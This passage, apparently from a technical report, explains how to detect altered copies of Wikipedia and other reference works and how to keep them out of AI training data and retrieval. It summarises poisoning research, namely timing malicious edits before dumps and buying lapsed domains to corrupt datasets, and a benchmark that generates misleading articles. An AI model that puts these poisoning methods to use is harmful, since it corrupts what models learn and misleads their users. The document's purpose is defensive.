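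DFRLab also asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Perplexity and Gemini about the network's content. None warned users about the network, even though some of the sources they cited described it as an influence operation. The test did not establish whether Wikipedia's links affected the answers, since the chatbots could have found the sites directly.

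## Finding altered copies by comparing them with the original

Anyone who has both versions of the dam article can find the changed water level in seconds. Doing this for millions of pages is harder, when nobody knows which page copies which article and most of the differences are harmless.

The comparison takes seven steps: find the likely original, choose the revision closest to the copy, pair up the sentences, list the words that differ, ignore formatting changes, sort the remaining changes by kind, and check the facts involved. Suppose the owner of an unfamiliar site copied the dam article from Wikipedia in September and changed 84 to 94. Wikipedia's editors then added a 40-word paragraph about a visitor centre to the original, and a crawler found the altered copy in December.

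### Finding the likely original

Exact copies are easy to find with a checksum, a short code computed from the whole text. But changing a single digit changes the checksum, so this method misses altered copies. *Winnowing* (Schleimer, Wilkerson and Aiken, 2003) describes a method for finding partial copies. The plagiarism-detection service MOSS uses this method.

Their software removes spaces, punctuation and capitals, cuts the text into overlapping runs of *k* characters, and hashes each run to get a number. It then slides a window of *w* numbers along the sequence and keeps the smallest number in each window as a fingerprint. In the paper's example, the numbers begin 77, 74, 42, 17, 98. With a window of four, the smallest number in the first window is 17. The same 17 is also the smallest in the second window, so the software records it only once. The full sequence of 17 numbers produces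 five fingerprints.

This method finds every shared passage of at least *w* + *k* − 1 characters. Such a passage contains *w* complete runs, enough to fill one window, and identical windows give the same fingerprint. On random data, the software keeps about 2/(*w* + 1) of the numbers. Schleimer and colleagues proved that no method that chooses from each window by its contents alone can keep fewer than 1.5/(*w* + 1).

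The same method works with words. With five-word shingles and a window of 16, it would detect any run of 20 shared words and keep about 70 fingerprints for the 600-word dam article. Changing 84 to 94 affects only five of the 596 shingles, so nearly all the fingerprints would stay the same. Searching an index of Wikipedia's fingerprints for them would find the original.

MinHash signatures, which dataset builders use for deduplication, are best at finding pages that nearly match from start to finish. Winnowing keeps more fingerprints for longer texts, so it could also find a copy of the dam article inside a 20,000-word page about the region's rivers.

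Alshomary and colleagues searched for reworded passages as well, which takes much more computing. Comparing each of 4.2 million Wikipedia articles with each of 591 million web pages in detail would have taken far too long. Their software first gave each passage a 16-bit code designed to be the same for similar passages, and considered only pairs of documents with a code in common. This cut the number of comparisons about a thousandfold. It then ranked the remaining pairs by the words they shared and aligned the best candidates, starting from matching three-word phrases.

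Even two months of computing on a cluster of 130 machines was not enough to find every copied passage. In a test on 1,000 long articles, the quick search kept only 66% of the reuse that a detailed comparison had found. The count of 1.6 million copied passages outside Wikipedia is therefore probably too low.

A search can also return the wrong original. Wikipedia's articles on the Polish villages of Niedźwiedzie and Zimna Woda have almost the same wording, but name different districts, provinces and nearby towns. Software that mistook one for a copy of the other would wrongly report half a dozen correct facts as altered. Alshomary and colleagues estimated that at least 87% of the 110 million cases of reuse within Wikipedia were of this kind. Checking that the two pages have the same title and subject would prevent most such mistakes.

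### Choosing the closest revision

Comparing the altered dam article with December's Wikipedia article would show two differences, the water level and the missing paragraph about the visitor centre. Comparing it with September's revision would show only the water level. For a frequently edited article, choosing the right revision could remove hundreds of irrelevant differences.

The Ruwiki researchers could match revision numbers because both sites ran on the same software, but most copies have no such numbers. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) instead used the text itself to find out how old the Wikipedia articles in AI training data were. They collected monthly versions of about 5,000 of the most-edited English articles, from April 2016 to April 2023. They then searched the training data with the first 512 words of each article and compared the ten best matches with every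 monthly version.

For each pair, they counted the single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other and divided by the length of the matched document. If the lowest result was under 0.2, they treated the document as a copy and assigned it to the month with that result. The altered dam article has about 3,600 characters and differs from September's revision by one character, which gives 1/3,600, or about 0.0003. The missing paragraph raises the result for December's revision to about 0.07, so September is the better match.

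Over 80% of the Wikipedia documents researchers found in RedPajama, an open training collection, matched versions from before 2023, although its builders had included a Wikipedia dump from March 2023. Most of the older versions came from web crawls. The builders of another collection, RefinedWeb, had excluded Wikipedia's own site, but the collection still contained copies from other sites.

These are among Wikipedia's most-edited articles, so copies of them go out of date unusually fast. A copy could also contain many altered facts and still fall within the 0.2 limit. The method would assign the altered dam article to September and count it as an ordinary old version. Dating a copy doesn't show that it is faithful, so the remaining steps are still necessary.

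### From matching sentences to changed words

The software next pairs each sentence in the copy with the most similar one in the chosen revision. If the dam article's sentence is "The maximum safe water level is 84 metres.", the altered version differs in one of 42 characters, which gives a similarity of 0.98. The Ruwiki researchers required at least 0.6 for a pair. Unpaired sentences count as inserted or deleted.

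A word-level diff then finds the longest sequence of words that appear in the same order in both texts and lists everything else. For the dam, that sequence has 599 words, and the diff marks "84" as deleted and "94" as inserted. The software should keep punctuation at this stage, even though winnowing discards it, because otherwise 8.4 metres and 84 metres could look the same.

A diff shows which words changed, but not whether the meaning did. *WikiAtomicEdits* (2018), a collection of small Wikipedia edits, includes a sentence that describes Paul Wheelahan as the son of a mounted policeman. Moving that description to the end of the sentence doesn't change the meaning. In another sentence, moving the phrase "his youngest son" makes it describe Bart instead of Todd Flanders. A diff would report a moved phrase in both cases, so a person or a language model still has to read the edits to tell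 whether the meaning changed.

Formatting creates more differences. The free software library mwedittypes, which the Ruwiki researchers used, separates changes in a Wikipedia article's text from changes in its links, categories, references and templates, which are reusable blocks such as the box of key facts beside many articles. In an example on the library's page on PyPI, a directory of Python software, an editor makes two changes to a short article about the painter Karl Josef Aigen. The editor turns his birthplace into a link and changes "Austrian painter" to "Austrian landscape painter" in a template. The library reports a new link and a changed template, but no change to the article's text.

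The second edit's new description contains information, so it would be risky to discard every template change as formatting. Templates often include a dam's height and water level too. If the site's owner had changed 84 to 94 only in the fact box, a program that looked only at text changes would have missed it.

The library offers a fast summary and a slower, more detailed one, which agree on about 90% of edits. The fast version can't detect moved text. Both can mistake the full stop in an abbreviation for the end of a sentence, and because Thai has no sentence punctuation, they treat each Thai paragraph as one sentence. They also need the source code of the Wikipedia article, which an ordinary website that copied the article won't have. To check such a copy, one has to reduce both pages to plain text and compare the tables separately.

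Reviewers also need context to judge a change. The software described in *Fair multilingual vandalism detection system for Wikipedia* (2023) extracts the whole paragraph around a changed passage, even if only one character is different. In the dam example, the paragraph would show a reviewer whether the changed number is the water level or the height of the wall.

### Sorting and checking the changes

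Six kinds of change deserve particular attention. The examples below are invented.

| Change | Original | Copy |
|---|---|---|
| Number | Maximum level of 84 metres | Maximum level of 94 metres |
| Date | Completed in 1962 | Completed in 1926 |
| Name | Built by the state water board | Built by a private company |
| Negation | Not safe above this level | Safe above this level |
| Deletion | Engineers repaired a leak in 1987 | Sentence missing |
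| Citation | Links to the operator's safety report | Links to an anonymous blog |

Software can find many of these changes with simple rules that look for changed digits, names, web addresses, or words such as "not" and "never". Deletions are harder to judge because everything left in the copy may be true. Ruwiki's article on Vladimir Samokish, for example, left out the reason for the sanctions against him. A changed citation may only repair a broken link, or it may make a false figure look well supported.

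There is no standard list of categories for sorting edits. *Making Revisions Understandable* (2026) surveyed schemes that sort edits by purpose and found that they ranged from flat lists to three-level hierarchies. Many give few examples, which makes them hard to compare. Language models can do some of the sorting. *WikiSTAR* (2026) describes a system that sorts edits to scientific Wikipedia articles into ten types, and compares seven models on edits labelled by people. The system is meant to track how the science in an article develops, so a developer looking for altered facts would need different categories.

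The last step is to find out which version is right. For the dam, a reviewer should check the source that Wikipedia cites and, if possible, the operator's own safety rules. Other mirrors of the article don't count as evidence. The reviewer also has to check what the number refers to. If the dam's wall is 94 metres high, a search for the dam and "94 metres" will find many reliable pages that give the height of the wall, not the water level.

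### Stale copies and the original's history

Stale copies are likely to be the main cause of false alarms. If a site copied the dam article in March, before the limit rose in June, its figure of 82 metres will look altered when compared with the 84 in the December revision. Comparing the copy with the closest revision instead should solve the problem, because the March revision also gives 82.

But sometimes no single revision matches. The site's owner might have copied the article in March, added a new paragraph from Wikipedia in September, and left the old water level in place. The closest revision might then be September's, which gives 84, and the diff would show 82 as a change. To handle such cases, the checker can search the original's history for each passage that differs. The sentence with 82 was there until June, but the sentence with 94 never was, so it needs an explanation.

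This search should use the whole phrase about the water level, because the number 94 could have appeared elsewhere in the article as a page number or the height of the wall. The software can check every saved revision for the phrase or use a tool that traces each word's history.

WikiWho, the best-known such tool, records the revision that introduced each word and every revision that removed or restored it. It first looks for paragraphs and sentences that match earlier revisions exactly, then compares the remaining words with a diff. *TokTrack* (Flöck, Erdogan and Acosta, 2017) used WikiWho to trace every word and punctuation mark in more than five million English Wikipedia articles. In the researchers' earlier tests, it correctly identified a word's original contributor 95% of the time.

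Processing the whole encyclopedia took about 25 days on a server with 20 processor cores, but checking one article is much quicker. WikiBlame, an older tool, searches an article's history on request and could take several minutes to trace a single word, according to The Signpost's *Recent research* (2017). WikiWho also covered only a few languages for years. It supported five language versions of Wikipedia when it moved to a new server, according to Wiki Education's *A new server for Authorship Highlighting data*.

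Word tracing can give badly wrong results. A user reported one such error in *Who Wrote That? is giving incorrect results* on Wikimedia Phabricator, where Wikipedia's developers track bugs. A tool based on WikiWho attributed the opening words of the article on the record *Yeah Yeah Yeahs* to an edit from March 2026, although the words had been in all 356 revisions since October 2003. Developers found that the tool was using results saved from an older version of the program. The newer version was closer but still wrong. It chose an edit from 2016, apparently because the article had once contained the same phrase twice.

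An error like this matters little if a reviewer only needs to know whether a phrase ever appeared in the article. It matters much more if they need to know how long the phrase was there, so they should open the relevant revisions before relying on the tool's dates.

### Old vandalism in the history

A match in the history shows only that Wikipedia once contained the passage, which may never have been true. Suppose a vandal changed the water level from 84 to 94 and another editor undid the change 20 minutes later. Wikipedia's software would still have saved the vandal's revision. A site that copied the article during those 20 minutes would have an exact copy of a real revision, with a false water level. Someone could also copy that revision deliberately so that the false figure appeared to have an innocent origin.

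By the end of October 2016, editors had removed about 43% of the 13.5 billion words and punctuation marks written in the Wikipedia articles that Flöck and colleagues studied, leaving 7.7 billion. Much of this removal was ordinary improvement, and some was vandalism, so removal alone doesn't show that a passage was false.

The reviewer should also check how long the passage lasted and why an editor removed it. If 82 stood for twelve years until an editor replaced it and cited a new safety order, the copy is just out of date. But if an editor removed 94 after 20 minutes with the note "undo vandalism", the copy's match with an earlier version does not rule out manipulation.

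Flöck and colleagues took a word's survival for 48 hours as a rough sign that other editors had accepted it. Earlier research had found that words were unlikely to be deleted after 48 hours or five further revisions. For an article about an obscure dam, the number of revisions is probably the better guide, because two days may pass without anyone reading it. A false claim with a convincing citation can pass either test. For example, Ron Stoner's invented card-game championship stayed on Wikipedia from early 2025 until 2026.

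Software can look for reverts, but it needs to allow for partial ones. Many programs look only for a revision identical to an earlier one, which shows that an editor has undone everything in between. An editor who restores 84 and also fixes a spelling mistake creates a revision that matches no earlier one. Flöck and colleagues traced individual words and found that 14.8% of revisions completely undid another edit, while the search for identical revisions flagged only 8.9%.

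### Why most warnings may be false

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms when altered copies are rare. In the Ruwiki study, Trokhymovych and colleagues found changes to the text of 0.96% of the pages. At that rate, 96 of 10,000 copied pages would be altered and 9,904 would not. Suppose a detector catches 95% of the altered pages and wrongly flags 5% of the others. It would flag about 91 altered pages and 495 faithful or outdated ones, so only 16% of its warnings would be correct.

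This share is the detector's precision. If *p* is the proportion of altered pages, *d* the proportion of them that the detector catches, and *f* the proportion of other pages that it wrongly flags, then

precision = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

| | 5% false alarms | 0.5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Altered pages flagged | 91 | 91 |
| Other pages flagged | 495 | 50 |
| Precision | 16% | 65% |

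Catching every altered page would barely improve precision, which would still be only about 16% with a 5% false alarm rate. Cutting that rate to 0.5% raises precision to 65% and reduces the pages reviewers must check from 586 to about 141. At five minutes a page, their work drops from 49 hours to about 12.

The history check is worth doing. If 80% of the unaltered pages were out of date, as in RedPajama's copies of heavily edited articles, a program that compared every page with the current original would wrongly flag more than 7,900 of them. Only about 1% of all the pages it flagged would have been altered.

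The figures of 95%, 5% and 0.5% are illustrative, not measured. The 0.96% comes from one fork and includes some harmless changes. If only a quarter of the changes made a statement false or misleading, precision for those changes would be lower still. But altered pages tend to cluster. In a group where three-quarters of the pages were altered, the detector with 5% false alarms would have 98% precision. A developer could therefore get far better results by starting with subjects that a site's owner has a reason to change.

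### Fact-checking without the original

A developer could also skip the comparison and have software check each article's claims against the web. *VEX-Bench* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how well this works. The researchers used seven language models and seven existing methods to produce 5,880 misleading articles on 60 news topics, such as inflation and measles. Half were invented, and half were rewrites of real articles. Two of the methods prompted the model to change exactly one fact in a real article.

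A fact-checking agent (a language model that could search the web) then split each article into 10 to 20 claims and looked for evidence for each. Another model rated how the article would appear to someone deciding whether to check it. The table shows average results for PoisonedRAG, one of the two methods, when used to change one fact and when used to invent an article.

| Measure | One fact changed | Article invented |
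|---|---|---|
| Claims that the agent found support for | 82.7% | 9.5% |
| Apparent credibility of sources (out of 100) | 91.4 | 79.7 |
| Resemblance to genuine journalism (out of 100) | 80.4 | 72.9 |
| Apparent effort needed to check (out of 100) | 38.8 | 52.3 |

The one-fact edits looked more credible and easier to check than the inventions, and most of their claims were supported. The agent had found support for about 96% of the claims in the real articles, so changing one fact would lower a score for the whole article only modestly. A developer who rejected articles with fewer than half of their claims supported would catch most of the inventions but could let most of the one-fact edits through.

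With the other one-fact method, MisinfoQA, the agent found support for 76.2% of the claims. It also found support for 53.1% of the claims in MisinfoQA's invented articles, probably because the instructions for writing them called for an informative article and did not mention falsehoods.

These percentages don't measure how often the agent identified the one fact that a model had changed, and Huang and colleagues did not report that rate. One false claim among 10 to 20 should lower the share of supported claims by 5 to 10 percentage points, but for PoisonedRAG it fell by 13.6 points. The models may have changed more than they were told to, the false fact may have affected several claims, or the agent may have failed to confirm some true claims.

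The agent also had instructions not to treat the original article as special evidence. A diff against the original would have identified the changed words directly, so the experiment shows how much harder the task is without one. Finding changes in an article about an obscure dam would probably be harder still, because news topics have many independent reports, while the dam may have only an encyclopedia article and its copies.

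Checking an article cost about 18 cents on average, compared with 1.5 cents to generate one. At 18 cents each, checking all 10,000 pages in the earlier example would cost about $1,800. Checking only the 586 pages flagged by the less accurate detector would cost about $105, and checking the 141 flagged by the more accurate one would cost about $25. Running the diff first makes sense because the agent can then concentrate on the facts that differ.

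### Where comparison fails

Rewording is the most common obstacle. On a standard test of plagiarism detection, Alshomary and colleagues' alignment software scored 0.84 out of 1 for passages copied without disguise, but 0.64 when the test also included disguised ones. Even once the original is found, a diff is of little use on text that a language model has thoroughly rewritten, such as many Grokipedia articles. Software has to extract the claims from both texts and compare those instead, which adds a new source of mistakes.

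Translation removes almost all the wording a copy shares with the original. A developer can translate the copy back, but the wording will still differ. Numbers and names usually change less than sentences do, so comparing them first may help. But an American version might give the dam's water level in feet, and the software would then have to recognise 276 feet as 84 metres and 308 feet as 94.

The 20-word fingerprint search can also miss very short copies. A forum post that repeats only the sentence about the water level shares too few words with the article to be found. Searching for shorter matches would find the post, but it would also flag many ordinary phrases that nobody copied.

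Many reference works have no public revision history. If a website gives a maximum dose of 45 milligrams and the current edition of a drug handbook gives 30, the website may have altered the figure or copied it from an older edition. Only the publisher's archive or a library's old copies could show which happened. Wikipedia has a similar gap, because its public history leaves out deleted pages. A site that still carries a deleted article may have an exact copy, but the public can no longer look up the original to check.

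A diff also can't show which text is right, because the canonical source can contain mistakes. Suppose a Wikipedia editor had misread the operator's report and typed 84, and an engineer corrected the figure to 94 on another site. The diff would show one changed number that never appeared in Wikipedia's history, just as it does for the forged article. A program that automatically restored the original's figure would put the mistake back.

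## Defences for crawlers and builders of training data

A developer building a training collection can be stricter than a fact-checker, because losing one page will hardly harm a collection of billions. The developer can keep out the altered dam article by preferring the original to its copies and leaving out anything doubtful, without having to prove that the article's water level of 94 metres is wrong.

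### Taking reference works from the publisher

The simplest precaution is to download a reference work from its publisher instead of relying on whatever a crawler finds. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Wikimedia Downloads* offers free copies of all its public wikis. The main files contain the source code that editors work on, so a developer has to convert it to plain text and could lose a figure in a fact box. Wikimedia Enterprise, the Foundation's commercial service, also supplies articles as readers see them, and a free account is enough.

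Several large AI companies now get Wikipedia this way. In January 2026, Wikimedia Enterprise (2026) named Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity as partners, alongside Google and others. Its customers can request single articles, download a whole language edition, updated hourly, or receive edits as they happen. For smaller developers, Wikimedia Enterprise (2025) released English and French articles for free on Kaggle, a site for sharing datasets, and updated them in May 2026.

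Including the official article adds the correct figure of 84 to the collection but does not remove the incorrect 94. A company that pays for Wikipedia's data may still train on a web crawl full of copies, and the partner announcement does not show how many partner companies remove those copies.

### Blocking known mirrors

Many developers already block the web addresses of spam and adult sites. When Li and colleagues built *CuraWeb*, their blocklist reduced the dataset from 41.4 billion pages to 39.1 billion. Adding Wikipedia's known mirrors to such a list would take very little computing and remove little original writing, since Alshomary and colleagues found that reused text made up over 90% of the main content on nearly all pages that contained it.

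A model trained only on RefinedWeb, whose builders blocked Wikipedia's own site but not its copies, could learn 94 without ever having seen 84.

Wikipedia's list of mirrors is compiled by hand, so it will always miss new sites. A developer could instead compare each new crawl with the official articles and block any site where most pages match. This would block all of Ruwiki, including the pages its editors changed. But it would miss a single altered article on a site whose other pages were original, so the developer also needs to compare individual pages. No published study seems to have measured how many false facts a mirror list keeps out of a model.

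### Deduplicating everything together

A developer can catch copies on unlisted sites by deduplicating the official articles and the web pages together. When a group of near-duplicates includes the official version, the software keeps that version and removes the others.

*MixtureVitae* (2025) describes a training collection whose builders chose not to remove near-duplicates across its sources, partly to preserve Wikipedia articles with different formatting. An altered copy of an article from one source could therefore remain in the collection beside the original from another.

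Looking for duplicates across a whole collection is possible but takes a lot of computing. *Gaperon* (2025), which describes a family of English and French models, took its English web text from a collection whose builders had deduplicated 99 Common Crawl releases together, removing 80% of the text. For the French text, the team ran short of memory, so they worked in two stages. They first removed near-duplicates within each of ten parts, cutting 3.5 trillion tokens to 2 trillion, then removed them across all the parts, leaving 822 billion. The second stage would catch two dam articles in different parts, a pair that Olmo's pipeline would probably miss.

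The bigger worry is that removing every copy makes models worse, as *FineWeb* found. *LLM360 K2* (2025), which describes another openly documented model, offers a possible reason. People repost articles they value, so the number of copies is a rough sign of quality, which deduplication removes. In *FineWeb2*, however, deduplication generally improved the models, though by amounts that varied widely between languages.

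A developer can remove duplicate copies and still give widely copied documents extra weight in training. *xGen-small Technical Report* (2025) describes recording how many Common Crawl releases and websites contain each document, and using these counts as one of several signs of quality. If the counts suggested that the dam article deserved extra weight, the developer could repeat the official version several times. The mirrors would then influence how often the model is trained on the article but not which water level it learns.

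According to the same report, a drawback of deduplication is that it removes variants whose different wording could be useful in training. This is a fair concern for ordinary prose, but an altered copy of a reference work adds almost no new wording, only a new figure.

### Quarantining copies that disagree

Keeping the official version removes the 94, but no one learns that it was there. To find out, a developer can first compare the copies in each group with the official article, using a diff and the article's revision history. According to *Olmo 3*, the Olmo researchers already calculate the exact similarity of every pair of pages in each group, so this comparison would probably be a modest addition.

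The developer can delete copies that differ only in formatting, as well as outdated copies, such as the one that gives the limit as 82 metres. If a copy has an unexplained change to a number, date or name, the developer should keep it out of training until someone has checked it, and should also look more closely at other pages from the same site.

Alshomary and colleagues found 1.6 million cases of copied Wikipedia text in a tenth of Common Crawl. If 0.96% of these had altered text, as on Ruwiki, a developer would quarantine about 15,000. Reviewing them at five minutes each would take about 1,280 hours. The developer could instead discard them all without review. Even if each case were a whole page, this would remove only about one page in 38,000.

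Some groups of near-identical pages have no official version, for example when a drug handbook's publisher doesn't release its text for training. If the pages in such a group come from several websites and disagree about a drug's maximum dose, the developer can hold back the whole group from training or delete only the sentence with the dose.

The table shows how these rules apply to an official copy of the dam article and the 20 web pages from the earlier example (the original, 18 exact mirrors and one altered copy).

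| Rule | What the model trains on |
|---|---|
| Deduplicate only the web pages and keep one at random | 84 from the official copy, plus a web page with a 1 in 20 chance of giving 94 |
| Deduplicate everything together and keep one at random | One version, with a 1 in 21 chance of giving 94 |
| Deduplicate everything together and keep the official copy | 84 |
| Keep the official copy and quarantine disagreements | 84, with a record of the site that gave 94 |

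These outcomes follow from the rules, but nobody seems to have tested the quarantine step in a real training pipeline. The last two rows also depend on the official copy being correct.

### Whether the original can be trusted

A Wikipedia dump preserves any vandalism on a page when the software copies it. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) estimated how often someone could get a false statement into a dump by editing an article just before it was copied. At the time, the software copied English Wikipedia twice a month in a predictable order.

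The researchers studied 18 months of past edits and made none of their own. They used editors' comments to identify reverts, and found that about 32% of reverts came more than an hour after the edit. They combined this with their estimates of when the software would reach each article, and concluded that at least 6.5% of well-timed malicious edits would have ended up in the dump. In 35 other languages, the share ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%.

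The estimate is cautious in some ways, because it allows only one attempt per article and uses timing assumptions that are unfavourable to the attacker. But it also assumes that Wikipedia would not block the accounts or limit their editing speed, so nobody could realistically alter 6.5% of the encyclopedia. Timing might not matter for a little-read article on a dam, because a false figure could stay there for weeks.

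Always preferring the official copy would make such an edit more damaging. If a vandal had changed 84 to 94 shortly before the dump, the software would keep the 94 and delete 19 web pages that gave 84. Quarantining the conflicting copies would instead let the developer see that the official copy disagreed with all 19 pages, and that the article had given 84 until just before the dump. The last revision with 84 would then be the safer choice.

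Carlini and colleagues also examined image collections that developers share as lists of web addresses and captions. Each user downloads the images separately, so an image can change after the collection's builders have checked it. If a site's domain name lapses, someone else can buy it and put different images at the old addresses. The researchers estimated that $60 a year would buy control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two widely used collections.

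Researchers bought several lapsed domains and recorded the incoming requests without supplying any images. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also looked for signs that anyone had already done this to two of the collections and found none.

Most text collections store the text itself, so someone who takes over a domain can't change the pages already collected from it. But a crawler may collect the new owner's pages on its next visit. If the domain is on a list of trusted sites because its previous owner was reliable, an altered copy could enter the training data. A list of blocked sites could also exclude a new owner who has done nothing wrong. Both lists need regular checks for changes of ownership.

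### What Wikimedia and dataset builders have changed

Carlini and colleagues proposed two changes to the dumps. The first was to copy the articles in random order over a longer period. They put the average time to detect vandalism at 2.5 hours, so spreading the copying over 24 hours would protect about 90% of articles (1 − 2.5/24) from edits that lasted 2.5 hours.

The second was to hold each dump for a day before release and apply any corrections from trusted editors. About half of reverts happen within five minutes and 90% within a day. The delay would cut the share of eventually reverted edits that remain in the dump from about 50% to 10%. Neither change would stop a false figure that nobody notices.

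The researchers told Wikimedia about the weakness before publishing, and Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged it. The dump system has since changed considerably. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026) records a January 2026 decision to publish a new set of exports and stop the mid-month dumps. Fewer dumps give an attacker fewer opportunities, but an error that gets in stays in the latest dump for longer.

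According to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Daily updated wmf_content.mediawiki_content_current_v1* (2025), the new exports of current articles draw on an internal table that Wikimedia's software updates daily. So the 2023 timing estimates may not apply to them. Neither record mentions random ordering or a delay for reverts. But Wikimedia's developers plan to keep producing one of the older files, which contains the articles without their discussion pages and suits training well. The original finding may still apply to that file.

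Wikimedia Enterprise offers something closer to the proposed delay. In April 2023, it suggested that customers could use information about a revision to decide whether to wait for a better one (Wikimedia Enterprise, 2023). Its later post, *More Data with every Article Revision and Probability of Revert*, describes a score that estimates how likely editors are to undo a revision. A developer could skip a revision with a high score and use the previous one.

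Scores that estimate whether an edit will be undone produce many false alarms. In one example from Wikimedia Enterprise, a revision of the article on the 2024 Summer Olympics was given a 72% probability of being undone, although the editor had made 1,632 edits and was only trying to simplify a cell in the fact box. In a project on Wikimedia Phabricator, the thresholds chosen for a moderators' tool would wrongly flag 15% of acceptable edits. Builders of training data can tolerate that rate because the previous revision is usually almost as good. The greater danger is that a plausible false change, such as 84 to 94 with a citation attached, might get a low score.

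Some builders of image collections also acted on the 2023 findings. Six of the ten collections now include a hash for each image, and Carlini and colleagues added a check to the most popular download tool. Three other collections, released after the first version of the paper, had no hashes.

### What hashes, signatures and provenance records prove

A cryptographic hash, such as SHA-256, is a checksum that is very hard to forge, because nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same checksum. A developer who downloads a Wikipedia dump can compute its hash and compare it with the one Wikimedia published. If they match, the file is the one that Wikimedia hashed.

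Wikimedia's developers built such a check into the new exports in late 2025. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Implement the data layout, UI, and documentation for the XML file export* (2025) describes a list of SHA-256 codes that comes with each export. The list is especially useful for copies of the dumps hosted by other organisations, because a developer can check those files against it.

The list of checksums must come from Wikimedia itself, since anyone who can replace both the file and the list can make them match. A digital signature reduces this risk. The publisher creates it with a secret key, and others can check it with the matching public key. The Wikimedia record describes checksums but no signatures.

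Neither method shows that the text is true. If a vandal's 94 was in the article when Wikimedia made the dump, the file's hash would still match. The owner of the site hosting the altered copy could also publish a valid hash and signature for it, which would prove only that nobody had changed the page since then.

A matching hash doesn't show that the publisher made the file correctly, because a hash computed from a faulty file will match every copy of that file. In September 2025, a user reported on Wikimedia Phabricator that an English Wikipedia dump was about 75 gigabytes, roughly three times its usual size. Another user guessed that 99% of users would not notice.

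Exact hash checks work badly on material that changes for harmless reasons. Of 3.3 million images in a 2018 collection, Carlini and colleagues found 2.9 million still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Discarding those that didn't match would remove 62% of the available images, although many had probably only been resized or compressed again. On web pages, a new advertisement or date changes the hash of the whole page.

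Besides a hash, the provenance record for the dam article could give the publisher, the revision number, the download date and the steps used to extract the text. The hash of a dump covers the whole file, so the developer would need to compute a separate hash for the extracted article. With this record, someone could trace a false water level to a particular revision and find every collection that included that revision.

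Wikimedia Enterprise supplies some of this information with each article, including the revision number, details about the editor and counts of warnings such as "citation needed". But its *What are Credibility Signals* states that these signals are not a judgement about accuracy or truth.

Carlini and colleagues also propose public logs of what dataset builders distribute. A log would make it harder to give one developer a file with the figure 84 and another a file with 94, but it would not help the developers decide which figure was right.

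### Auditing crawls and correcting trained models

An audit can find altered copies that earlier checks missed. Auditors should search the final training collection as well as the crawl, because filtering removes most pages. For each official article, they can look for near-copies, list the facts that differ and record the sites responsible. DFRLab's search for propaganda in Common Crawl shows that outsiders can audit a public archive, but they can't audit a company's private collection.

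Auditors also need to decide how to count repeated pages. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* kept all 118 million state media articles for auditing, because developers who train on FineWeb train on the repeats too. For retrieval, it used only the 58 million left after removing repeats. Similarly, an audit of altered copies should include repeats to estimate how often an alteration appears in a model's training data, but remove them to count the separate pages that contain it.

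If the model has already trained on the altered article, the most reliable fix is to remove the article from the training data and retrain from scratch. That would be far too expensive just to correct one water level, so most developers would have to wait until they train their next model.

Further training on accurate articles might help in the meantime, but the false answer might survive it. When experiments taught models false versions of facts they already knew, the true answers likewise often survived and appeared when the question was worded differently. Developers can also check the model's answers against a database, as Alber and colleagues did for medical relationships, but this works only if the database covers the fact. No published study seems to have tested how well any of these methods removes a figure learned from an altered reference work.

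### Objections to preferring the original

Lists of mirrors go out of date, but developers can build a fresh list from each crawl. They can also deduplicate against the official articles, which catches near-copies on new sites, though heavily reworded copies will still get through.

A more serious objection is that these rules treat lawful changes as contamination. Some forks correct mistakes or serve readers whom Wikipedia neglects. A site with careful translations may also have many pages copied from the original, so blocking the whole site would remove the translations too.

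Comparing individual pages is fairer than blocking whole sites because it spares translations and articles that a fork's editors have thoroughly rewritten, which share too few words with the original to count as near-duplicates. Corrected copies are harder to handle. If an engineer republished the dam article and changed 84 to 94 because Wikipedia was wrong, the software would remove the only accurate version. Quarantine would keep it available for review, but a developer who discarded everything in quarantine would lose the correction.

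Relying on the publisher also spreads its mistakes and omissions. Wikimedia Enterprise describes the standard for contributions as "verifiability, not truth", so an article can follow Wikipedia's rules and still repeat an error from a published source. Mirrors may preserve useful articles that Wikipedia has deleted, and blocking the mirrors would exclude those articles.

A developer who prefers the original to its copies can still use sources other than Wikipedia. The dam operator's safety report is not a near-duplicate of the encyclopedia article, so it would stay in the collection even if it gave a different water level. Removing the 18 mirrors loses no independent evidence. For protection against Wikipedia's own mistakes, the safety report is more useful than any number of mirrors.

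## Defences for retrieval systems

The builder of a training collection can leave out a doubtful page and lose almost nothing, but a retrieval system has only a handful of pages from which to answer a waiting user. Suppose someone asks for a dam's maximum safe water level, and the search returns five versions of one encyclopedia article. Wikipedia's original and a mirror give 84 metres, while three altered copies give 94.

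### Choosing between conflicting copies

If the software passes all five pages to a model, the model may well answer 94, because repetition can outweigh a better source. The table shows what other approaches would do with the five pages, and what they would do if the search had returned only one altered copy.

| Approach | All five pages fetched | Only an altered copy fetched |
|---|---|---|
| Go by the majority of pages | 94 | 94 |
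| Use the highest-ranked source | 84, if Wikipedia ranks highest | 94 |
| Keep one near-duplicate at random | 94 in three cases out of five | 94 |
| Group pages by lineage, then prefer the original | 84 | 94 |
| Show the disagreement | Both figures | 94, with no sign of a disagreement |
| Decline unless two independent sources agree | No answer | No answer |
| Check the current Wikipedia article | 84 | 84 |

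When the search returns only the altered copy, the system has no other version to compare it with. It has to look for the original separately or decline to answer.

A system that declines to answer without two independent sources will often withhold correct information about obscure facts. If the encyclopedia article is the only source for the water level, the system will refuse to give the correct figure of 84 as well as an altered one.

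Showing a disagreement between sources works well if the answer explains it. A user who reads that "sources give 84 or 94 metres" may think that two engineers disagree. It would be more helpful to say that Wikipedia gives 84 metres and that three sites with near-identical copies of its article give 94.

A developer might also accept any figure that at least two pages support. *Split the Labor* (Wu, 2026) shows why a fixed number is a poor rule. In one example, a claim starts with a 20% chance of being true, and each page supports it 90% of the time if it is true and 20% of the time if it is false. The two-page rule would accept the claim whether two of three pages support it or two of six. But the chance that the claim is true rises to about 39% in the first case and falls to about 0.1% in the second, because four of the six pages did not support it.

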